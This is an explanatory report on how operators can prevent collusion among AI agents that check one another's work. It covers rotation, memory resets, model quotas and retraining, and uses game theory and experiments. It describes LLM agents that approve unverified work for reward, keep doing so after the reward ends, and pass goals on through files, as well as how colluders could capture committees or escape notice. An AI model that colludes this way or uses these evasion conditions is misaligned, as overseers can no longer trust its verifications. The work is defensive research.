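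On a committee, a partnership ends when either partner leaves, so it is usually shorter than a member's term. If the operator replaces two randomly chosen members of a committee of nine after each round, two colluders have a 58% chance of both staying, which is enough to sustain collusion when d equals g. If the operator replaces three members, the chance is 42%, which is too low. Members then serve three rounds on average, but the average partnership lasts only 1.7 rounds.

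Meeting the condition makes lasting collusion possible but does not guarantee it. The condition assumes that colluders punish betrayal as harshly as possible, and colluders that forgive a betrayal need longer partnerships to sustain collusion. It also assumes that agents weigh future gains against present ones, which language-model agents may not do.

Even people respond to the chance of meeting again less sharply than the formula implies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* found that people cooperated in this game 9% of the time when they played only once, and still only 38% of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another.

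### Announced and random end dates

So far the agents have not known which round would be their last. If the operator announces that a partnership will end after ten rounds, neither agent has anything to lose by betraying the other in the tenth, so both do. Since they will betray each other in the tenth round whatever happens, they have nothing to lose by doing so in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. In theory, an announced end date prevents collusion however distant it is, whereas a random one prevents it only if partnerships are short on average.

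However, this theory relies on strong assumptions about the agents. To give up collusion in the first round, an agent has to reason back through all ten and trust that its partner has done the same. If it instead expects its partner to keep colluding until betrayed, it does best by colluding for nine rounds and betraying in the last, and the operator would have prevented very little collusion.

A short partnership with a random end is a more robust defence against collusion. If the chance of meeting again is below the threshold, an agent does better by betraying its partner in the first round, even if that partner would have cooperated forever. The agent only has to compare two options to work this out. One-round partnerships have both advantages, because their end is known and immediate.

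### When partners meet again

The value of p depends on the kind of rotation the operator uses. Replacing agents ends a partnership for good, whereas reshuffled partners may meet again many rounds later.

Imagine that an operator pairs N agents at random in every round, for example as authors and checkers, and that they recognise one another. A given partner turns up with a probability of 1 / (N − 1) per round. The expected value of that partner's future favours is

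δg / ((1 − δ)(N − 1))

and the two can keep colluding if this is at least d. In a pool of 100, with δ at 0.95, it comes to 0.19g, so even a small temptation to betray would end the arrangement. In a pool of 20 it is exactly g. Reshuffling 20 or fewer agents would therefore fail to stop collusion when d equals g.

More patient agents can collude in larger pools. If δ is 0.99, the limit rises from 20 agents to 100. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) makes the more general point that partners who recognise each other can punish betrayal pair by pair, but in a very large group they meet too rarely for this to work. Changing pseudonyms would protect small pools, at least if agents cannot identify one another by their behaviour.

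### How strangers can enforce an arrangement

Even agents that never recognise a partner may be able to sustain collusion if the whole pool takes part. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies people who meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, and shows that they can cooperate as a community even when each knows only their own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) extends the result. The mathematics is the same if the players are AI agents and cooperation means approving one another's faulty software.

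The mechanism is contagious punishment. Every agent cooperates until a partner betrays it, and from then on it betrays everyone it meets. After one betrayal, two agents betray others, then up to four, then up to eight. If the number doubles every round, the punishment reaches all 100 agents in a pool within seven rounds. If only the victim punished the betrayer, the victim would wait 99 rounds on average to meet it again.

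An agent that betrays a stranger must expect most of the pool to stop cooperating with it soon, even though nobody knows that it was the first to betray. It therefore cooperates if it cares enough about the future, and Ellison found that this does not require extreme patience. The arrangement can also survive a small amount of noise and still give its members nearly the full benefit of cooperation.

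Cooperation is easier still if each agent has a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically with its conduct. Kandori showed that a community whose members have such labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. A public record of each agent's votes could serve as such a label, so an operator that needs voting records to detect collusion should keep them from the agents.

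### Placing honest agents in the pool

Colluders who follow a contagious punishment rule cannot tell an honest agent from a colluder that has betrayed its partner, since both refuse to approve faulty software. In the pool with 20 colluders and 80 honest agents, a colluder's first random partner has an 81% chance of being honest, so most colluders would stop colluding after one round if they followed this rule.

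Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Ellison's own warning that a single "crazy" player who always defected would defeat contagious strategies. They prove a much broader result, which covers every strategy the other players could adopt, however patient those players are. It applies to large groups in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.

In their model, some players are committed to one action whatever happens. Here these are the honest agents, which always refuse to collude, and the remaining agents are self-interested. The argument has four steps:

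1. A self-interested agent considers refusing every time, as an honest agent does. If the pool contains n honest agents, the others now see the behaviour they would expect from n + 1.
2. If n + 1 honest agents were about as likely as n to begin with, the change has little effect on how the group behaves. The agent can therefore expect almost the same payoff as an honest one.
3. Honest agents cannot be doing much better than self-interested ones, or the latter would switch to refusing.
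4. Whenever a self-interested agent colludes, however, an honest agent does better in that round, because it benefits from favours and gives none. The gap can stay small only if self-interested agents rarely collude.

Sugaya and Wolitzky express this as a limit. The share of rounds in which a self-interested agent colludes is at most

Δ × (1 + c) / c

where later rounds count for less. On a scale on which all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, c is the least by which refusing beats colluding in any round. Δ measures how easily the group could detect one extra refusal. It is 0 if one more honest agent would make no difference to what the group expects, and 1 if it would always be noticed.

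The limit is strict only for large pools. Suppose d equals g, an agent loses g when a partner betrays it, and each agent has an independent 10% chance of being honest. Self-interested agents can then collude in at most 5% of rounds in a pool of 10,000, but the limit is 52% in a pool of 100. Raising the chance of honesty to 80% lowers the smaller pool's limit only to 39%. Actual collusion may be much rarer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

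An operator who adds honest agents to a pool should therefore keep their number uncertain. If the colluders know that there are exactly ten, they can tell from an eleventh refusal that one of their own has broken the arrangement, and they can threaten to end it in response. Δ is then 1 and the theorem gives no protection. If the number is random, adding more honest agents helps, but with diminishing returns. In a very large pool where honest agents are a small minority, the operator needs about four times as many of them to halve the limit.

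Honest agents must also be hard to identify. If the 20 colluders in the pool of 100 can recognise one another, for example by a phrase in their messages, they can ignore the honest agents and punish betrayal as a group. If they all hear of a betrayal at once, the betrayer loses the favours of 19 partners instead of one. With δ at 0.95 and random pairs, those favours are worth 3.6g, compared with 0.19g from a single partner. The 80 honest agents would still limit how often colluders meet, but would no longer make them distrust each other.

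In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2017), each player sees a few of its partner's past actions. A small number of committed players destabilises the earlier methods of sustaining cooperation, but a combination of strategies survives them. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) shows that cooperation can also fail in large groups whose members can reward and punish particular individuals, if the committed players' action secures them more than the group's average payoff.

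All of these results concern agents that are tempted to refuse, which colluders with a shared hidden goal may not be.

### Bribery experiments with changing partners

A German government directive of 1998 called for regular staff rotation in sensitive posts to prevent corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

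Half the players acted as firms and half as officials. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of two talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of one to nine talers. Officials who accepted received three times that amount. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave each of the two players 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also cost each of the 16 other players in the session three talers. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery.

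Abbink paired 54 people at random in every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same rules. With changing partners, the average offer from firms to officials fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers. The share of manipulated decisions fell further, from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials were also less likely to return the favour when they received an offer.

Fixed pairs in this experiment exchanged bribes even though they knew that there would be 30 rounds. In theory, they should have reasoned back from the last round to the first and never exchanged any. An operator could not have relied on a distant end date to prevent this, whereas changing partners prevented about two thirds of the manipulated decisions.

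Even when partners changed, some officials returned favours to firms they could not expect to recognise again. Firms also carried their experience from one official to the next. Of the 18 firms whose offers Abbink could compare after manipulated and honest decisions, 16 offered more after a manipulated one, although their next official was usually someone else. This resembles how contagious punishments spread between strangers, but the firms may simply have been revising their guess about how officials in general behave.

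The experiment has two weaknesses. Abbink did not randomly assign volunteers from a single pool to fixed or changing partners, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Each firm also met only three officials, in random order, but the players did not know this. The experiment therefore shows the effect of anonymous reshuffling in a small pool that players probably thought was larger.

In other experiments, rotation also made officials less cooperative, but its effect on firms varied. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries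 returned favours less often to strangers than to regular partners. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Rotation may achieve little if the party under inspection still chooses the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution, but could use the same firm for at most three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system was still largely corrupt.

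Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers reported 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors often did not take them.

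A three-year limit does not remove the incentive to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues explain that an auditor known for leniency is more likely to be hired by the same plant or another one. This reputation works like one of Kandori's labels, because it lets a new client reward the auditor for leniency toward an earlier one. These figures don't measure the limit's effect, since every plant was subject to it and reporting might have been worse without it.

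In a trial that covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants by lot;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits;
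- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the new rules rather than from better auditors.

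We cannot tell how much of the effect came from the lottery, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they also expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose, so a lottery needs independent checks. Checks alone give only weak incentives if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and a lottery would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

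Some separate evidence supports the accuracy payments. When the payments began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the old one. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the payments to auditors at random. According to 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

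For a committee of AI agents, the closest equivalent would be to assign checkers at random, pay or score them independently of their verdicts, and have someone repeat a random sample of their checks. The trial supports using these measures together, but gives no reason to expect the same result from rotation alone.

### The cost in expertise

The more often an operator rotates agents, the less experience they have of their current work. Abbink notes that rotating officials in a public administration need time to settle into each new post, more training, and a broader education that makes them more expensive to employ. His experiment did not measure these drawbacks, because each decision was as simple for a newcomer as for someone with experience.

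Some customs services move officers between offices at regular intervals, a policy that U4, an anti-corruption research centre, has reviewed. An officer who moves still knows the tariff rules but has to learn which goods and traders pass through the new office. Rotation removes any corrupt relationships the officer had at the old office, but it also removes useful knowledge about local smuggling.

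Fresh AI agents need less training than new officials, since each copy of a model starts with the same general skills. But they lack knowledge of the particular case, such as why a team wrote its software in an unusual way or which faults earlier checks found. Suppose a checker misses 30% of bugs in its first round and 10% afterwards. If a committee replaces three of its nine members after each round, a third of the members are always new, so members miss an average of 16.7% of bugs. The operator must decide whether preventing collusion is worth the additional missed bugs. More frequent draws also give colluders more chances to capture a committee.

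Departing agents can leave notes for their successors so that less project knowledge is lost, but the notes could also pass on the habits that rotation is meant to end. If an earlier checker has written that a certain author's tests need no verification, a new agent may accept this as an ordinary fact about the project. The operator could limit the notes to facts that a newcomer can check, such as the location of a known bug, and exclude judgements about other agents.

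The operator could also rotate the members who vote and keep an experienced agent to answer their questions. The committee would retain its knowledge of the case, and the permanent agent would have no vote to trade. That agent could still mislead newcomers who depend on its explanations, so the operator would need to check some of its answers independently.

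## What happens when one of two colluding AI agents is replaced

In Cahyono's experiments, a colluder usually continued after its partner was replaced. It would have had no reason to continue if colluders helped each other only to be repaid later. Whether the replacement joined in depended largely on whether approving unverified work still earned a reward.

### A rule the agents cannot follow

The experiment uses a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has four steps:

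1. Each agent tests a different Python function and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents send each other two messages of at most 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only on the basis of the complete log of the other's tool calls.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether the verdicts were right, then writes a private note for its own later use.

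The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so the agents can never send them and must always reject to follow the rule. However, an agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. Most of the work is correct, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

The agents are breaking their rule to get a higher score, but the rule is impossible to follow, so relying on a good summary is also sensible. Cahyono therefore treats the collusion as an adaptation when it starts, and as a problem only when it persists.

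Cahyono let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. Cahyono resumed each history many times, making a different change each time, to compare the effects of the changes on the same history. There were 45 histories, 15 each from OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded in ten episodes, so any collusion that continued without the reward must have come from the agents' history.

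Stopping the reward did not end the collusion. When a notice told the agents that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." An unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect. When a message also named the violation, collusion fell to 19% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% with DeepSeek and 86% with Gemini.

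### Replacing one agent or both

The table shows how often both agents accepted in the five episodes after a replacement. In the runs without a reward, the agents were not told that the reward had stopped.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped, both replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
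| Reward continues, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Without the reward, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the new agent never accepted unverified work. The remaining colluder still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders had accepted more often with their former partners (88% and 100%), so the new agent may have led them to follow the rule more often. Telling GPT-6-Luna colluders that their partner was new made no difference.

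In this game, one honest agent is enough to prevent collusion because both agents have to accept. A committee that decides by majority has less protection. If five of its nine members are colluders and the operator replaces one, the other four need only one more vote for a majority.

When the reward continued, no pair colluded in the first episode after the replacement, because the newcomer always began by rejecting. But within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. When Cahyono replaced both agents, this happened in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. New DeepSeek pairs start colluding so quickly that a remaining colluder could hardly speed them up.

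Collusion returns faster when one colluder remains because that agent already accepts, so only the newcomer has to change. There is weaker evidence that the colluder persuades the newcomer. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often beside a colluder than agents in entirely fresh pairs did, in 49% of their verdicts compared with 22%. The figures were 40% and 31% for GPT-6-Luna, and 79% in both cases for DeepSeek. Newcomers seem to have learned mostly from the reward.

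Collusion also re-formed when the newcomer came from another developer. It did so within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, whereas two fresh agents from the same pair of models began colluding in that time in 38 of 90. The newcomer's model made a large difference. With a GPT-6-Luna colluder, collusion re-formed in 12 of 15 runs when the newcomer was a DeepSeek model but in only six of 15 when it was a Gemini model. Cahyono tested newcomers from other developers only with the reward in place.

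An operator who cannot change the reward would do better to replace both agents together than one after the other, and would have to do it often. The saved pairs took an average of six episodes to reach their second collusive episode with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek and nearly seven with Gemini. Replacing both agents every two or three episodes would have interrupted many pairs before then, but the agents would have lost everything they had learned about the work.

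### Erasing all or part of the memory

An operator can also keep the agents and erase their memories. Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents and deleted different parts of both agents' memories. The table gives the percentage of the next five episodes in which both accepted.

| Removed from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
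| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only a full reset worked for all three models. Deleting the messages was enough for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek, apparently because its agents could recover the habit from any part of their records. An operator who tests a partial reset on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

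For Gemini, the result also depended on how the collusion had begun. In the five pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work, collusion continued in 96% of episodes after Cahyono deleted the messages. In the ten pairs where one agent had first relaxed the rule privately, it fell to 22%. Cahyono suggests that agents with an explicit agreement had also repeated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

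A small test on five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests a milder option: letting agents forget gradually. After the reward ended, agents that could remember only the last two episodes stopped colluding immediately. Agents that remembered the last five colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, by which time they had forgotten every rewarded episode. Agents with full memories were still colluding in 72% of episodes at the end. The collusion seems to have depended on remembering the reward, so a short memory might not help while the reward continues.

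A reset must also clear information stored outside the agents' memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent's harmful goal could carry over to a later session. When the researchers removed the memory system, models passed the goal on through files instead.

### Making the rule possible to follow

The collusion also ended when Cahyono removed its cause by notifying the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. Cahyono then made Bob's work faulty for three episodes to see whether Alice would accept it out of habit. Alice accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and two of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted no faulty work.

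This repair needed no replacement, reset or monitor, but Cahyono knew the cause because it was built into the game. In a real system, the operator may not know which rule or reward is leading agents to collude.

The quick recovery also suggests that these colluders had little loyalty to each other. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna colluders whether their partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if they truthfully said no. They did not lie in any of their 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier one, colluders accepted faulty work in only two of 27 cases. They had mainly learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence. Agents that share a hidden goal might behave differently, and repairing a rule would give them no reason to stop colluding.

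The main results come from one game, played only by pairs. In a smaller test with database searches instead of code, GPT-6-Luna colluders again kept accepting in 25 of 50 verdicts after a replacement. But once told that the reward had stopped, the pairs colluded in only one episode in 25. Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. All agents kept a full transcript of earlier episodes, whereas many real agents work from summaries.

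### Pricing programs with new partners

Cahyono's experiments replaced colluders with fresh agents rather than reshuffling existing ones. Researchers have tested reshuffling on simpler programs that learn to set prices through Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with its estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the last prices it and its rival charged. It updates the estimates as it plays. The colluding programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues worked this way.

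In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took programs that had been trained in separate pairs, stopped their learning and matched them with new partners. Prices fell to the competitive level on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test with programs from 1,024 pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a new one. The average fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

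Both studies attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning each program has learned to respond to one particular rival. As training goes on, a pair tries fewer combinations of prices, so much of each program's table stays almost untrained. A new rival's prices make the program use those parts of its table, where its choices are close to random.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no working punishment in these pairs, although the collapse seems to support the theory that collusion depends on future rewards and punishments. When one program cut its price, its rival cut its own for a few rounds, but it usually did the same when the program raised its price. A program would have earned 17.5% more on average by undercutting its rival in the most profitable way, and the programs kept colluding because they never tried this.

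If the programs continue to learn, they can collude again. Calvano and colleagues found that changing partners cut the programs' extra profit from 85% to about 20% of what a monopoly would gain, but that this profit partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive a change of partner without further learning. They gave each program only its own last price as information, which forced it to learn a simpler strategy that didn't depend on the rival. In some versions of the market, this kept prices high with new partners.

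The language-model colluders' habit can similarly carry over to a new partner, because an agent that treats a summary as enough can do so with anyone's work. It may not carry over to every kind of partner, though. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language-model pricing agents did not sustain collusion with Q-learning programs, but did with a language model of a different size.

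Another difference is that the pricing programs met other colluders, while Cahyono's colluders met fresh agents. Suppose two of Cahyono's colluders from different pairs meet after the reward has stopped. If each accepts as often as it did beside a fresh agent, and independently of the other, both will accept in 53% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 98% for DeepSeek and 31% for Gemini. Cahyono did not test this, but the calculation suggests that reshuffled language-model colluders could collude with their new partners immediately.

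### How reshuffling could spread collusion

Reshuffling also brings colluders into contact with more honest agents. If colluding is a habit that others can pick up, this could increase the number of colluders. A simple model shows how fast that might happen. It assumes that the operator pairs all agents at random in each rotation, that every colluder converts half of the honest partners it meets, and that no colluder ever reforms. If x is the share of colluders, the share after the next rotation is

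x + ½ × x × (1 − x)

because x × (1 − x) is the share of agents that are honest and meet a colluder. A share of 10% grows to 14.5% after one rotation, 20.7% after two and about 51% after five. If the operator had left the agents in fixed pairs, the colluders could have converted only their own partners, and their share could not have exceeded 20%.

In the running example, the number of colluders in a pool of 100 would grow from 20 to about 50 after three rotations. The probability that they capture a committee of nine would rise from 1.5% to about 50%.

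Replacement can stop the growth, but under these assumptions it has to be extensive. Suppose the operator replaces a share r of all agents, chosen at random, after each rotation. A small group of colluders grows by half in each rotation before the replacements, so it shrinks only if

1.5 × (1 − r) < 1

which means replacing more than a third of the pool every time. Replacing a fifth would let colluders grow to half the pool and hold them there.

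The conversion rate of one half is an assumption. At a rate of 10%, the share of colluders would reach only about 15% after five rotations. In Cahyono's experiments, Gemini was the main model in which contact with a colluder clearly made newcomers more likely to accept, and this happened only while the reward continued. Once the reward stopped, no newcomer accepted, and some colluders accepted less often than before. Without the reward, reshuffling might reduce collusion, because most colluders would meet honest partners.

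Research on how language-model agents form conventions comes closest to testing the model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered their last five meetings but did not know who their partners were. Despite the constant reshuffling, groups of 24 agents settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds, and groups as large as 200 also settled on one.

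A determined minority could also overturn an established name, but only above a certain size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the minority size needed in large groups of agents. For one pair of words and one DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents were enough to replace the first word with the second, but the reverse change took more than 63%. If collusion spreads in this way, any agents that a small group of colluders converts may soon revert, whereas in the simple model any group keeps growing. Collusion may also spread less easily than a name, because colluders ask their partners to break a rule, while all names in these experiments were equally acceptable.

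### Retraining the agents

An alternative to changing partners is to train agents not to pick up the habit. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PROVE* with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model, using the same verification game but with five rounds of messages instead of two.

The game's feedback teaches agents to collude. If a partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent that has not seen the log expects 10p points for accepting and 10(1 − p) for rejecting. The untrained model did 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting was worth 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. An agent that follows the rule therefore gets feedback most of the time that it was wrong. More than half of the untrained agents had accepted without the log by the third episode, and all of them had by the sixth. A fresh replacement agent would face the same feedback.

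A penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be very large to outweigh this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting faulty work. Rejecting without the log is the better choice only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At 87%, the extra penalty must exceed about 11 points, and at 95% it must exceed 36. Agents that are better at their work are therefore harder to stop from approving one another's work without checking it.

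PROVE instead bases the training reward on whether the agent received the log. With the complete log, an agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without it, the agent gets 0 points for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. Rejecting is therefore the better choice without the log, but an agent can earn more by obtaining the log and judging correctly. The agents still see the game's original feedback, and the new reward is used only to update the model during training.

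Luo and colleagues also rewarded the agents for doing their own tasks correctly. A third of the way through training, a version without this reward did 80.8% of its tasks correctly, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and it colluded three times as often.

After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, the model colluded in 1.0% of episodes on new tasks, down from 65.0%. It did 86.5% of its tasks correctly, compared with 87.0% before. In a version of the game where agents could send full logs, it accepted about 92% of the work that arrived with one, as often as before, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. It still accepted work without the complete log in 33% of all verdicts in that version, down from 47.5%, but in many of these cases the log was nearly complete, or complete except for formatting.

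The training also worked when only one of the two agents had received it. Over ten episodes, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its untrained partner still did so in 69.0%. If this carried over to a larger pool, trained agents would slow the spread of collusion under reshuffling, and an operator would not have to train every agent at once.

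The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues exclude rules that depend on whether an agent weighed the evidence fairly, because a program can't check that, though it can check whether the agent received a complete log. The trained model also followed a reworded version of the rule, but Luo and colleagues did not test it on a different kind of rule or in groups of more than two agents.

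## Requiring different models on a committee

An operator may require different models on a committee to keep one model family from supplying a majority and to make tacit collusion harder. The operator can calculate whether a quota prevents a majority, but experiments have so far given mixed results on whether different models collude less.

### What a quota guarantees

Suppose the pool of 100 contains five model families with 20 agents each, and the operator allows each family at most two of the nine seats. The operator draws agents one at a time and skips any whose family already has two. If all 20 colluders come from one family, they get at most two seats, and if they come from two families, they get at most four. They can't reach the five seats they need for a majority in either case.

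Three families can supply six members, so colluders in three families can capture the committee. If those families contain seven, seven and six colluders, the probability of capture is 0.8%, about half the 1.5% without a quota. If each of the five families contains four colluders, the probability is 1.7%, slightly higher than without a quota, because under the quota each colluder drawn lowers the chance of drawing another only for the same family's other seat.

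A quota can backfire when families differ in size. Suppose a committee has nine seats, with at most two per family. If the 80 honest agents all come from two families and the 20 colluders are the only members of three smaller ones, the honest agents can hold only four seats, and the colluders get the other five every time. An owner who knows about the quota therefore has a reason to register agents from rare families. A cap of four seats per family would let more honest agents in, but colluders from two families could capture the committee. The operator should check how many agents each family has in the pool before setting a cap.

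The quota also gives less protection against blocking. Under a two-thirds rule, two families can supply the four members needed to block an approval.

The operator must also decide which models count as one family. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek's own larger model. The resulting model could share blind spots with either developer's models.

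### Which differences weaken tacit collusion

Keppo and colleagues used that model to test which differences between pricing agents weaken collusion. They began with a model of two sellers that works like the earlier one of agents trading favours, except that a rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ. If g is again the gain per round from collusion and d the extra gain from one betrayal, a seller with discount factor δ keeps to the high price if

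δ ≥ d / (d + ρg)

If d equals g, δ must be at least 0.5 when the rival always notices, and at least 0.8 when the rival notices only a quarter of the time. Both sellers have to meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion. Collusion is also weaker when a seller cannot see its rival's prices, because the rival can undercut with little risk.

In the experiments, each agent set a price in every round for a product that cost $1 to supply. It saw its own prices, sales and profits, and normally its rival's prices, from up to 100 past rounds. Its prompt specified how much to value future profits but not how customers respond to prices. The agents could not send messages. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly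 price about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Agent and fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | did not settle |
| Agent and Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | did not settle |
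| Two patient agents of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | did not settle |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals, different information or different ways of learning, but a difference in model size barely lowered the price. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, held a fairly steady price early on, and the one with 14 billion gradually learned to follow it. This took more than twice as long as with two models of equal size, which could help an operator who replaces agents often. But both models came from the same family, so the test does not show what happens with models from different developers.

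The figures for three or more sellers understate collusion because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as sellers join. According to the experiment's demand formula, it is $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so the prices charged were 46%, 23% and 15% above it. The same formula gives a monopoly price of $2.00 for three sellers, exactly what the three agents charged on average. A third seller therefore did not weaken collusion, and five sellers still charged well above the competitive price. In conditions where prices did not settle, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the last round, so the typical price was higher.

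In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents raised prices by 57%. Pairing agents with different levels of patience reduced the increase to 36%, and giving them unequal information reduced it to 42%, so a good deal of collusion remained. Telling both agents to avoid collusion lowered prices much further, to 29% below the competitive level, barely above cost.

For a committee, the closest equivalent to withholding a rival's prices is hiding members' votes from one another. As with reviewers' secret bids, colluders then cannot check how the others voted, even if every member runs on the same model.

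### Mixing models from different developers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether models from different developers collude less. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a similar market, again without messages. The sellers used the cheapest models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee set up four markets in which all sellers used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one in which each seller used a different model. Each market was run 20 times.

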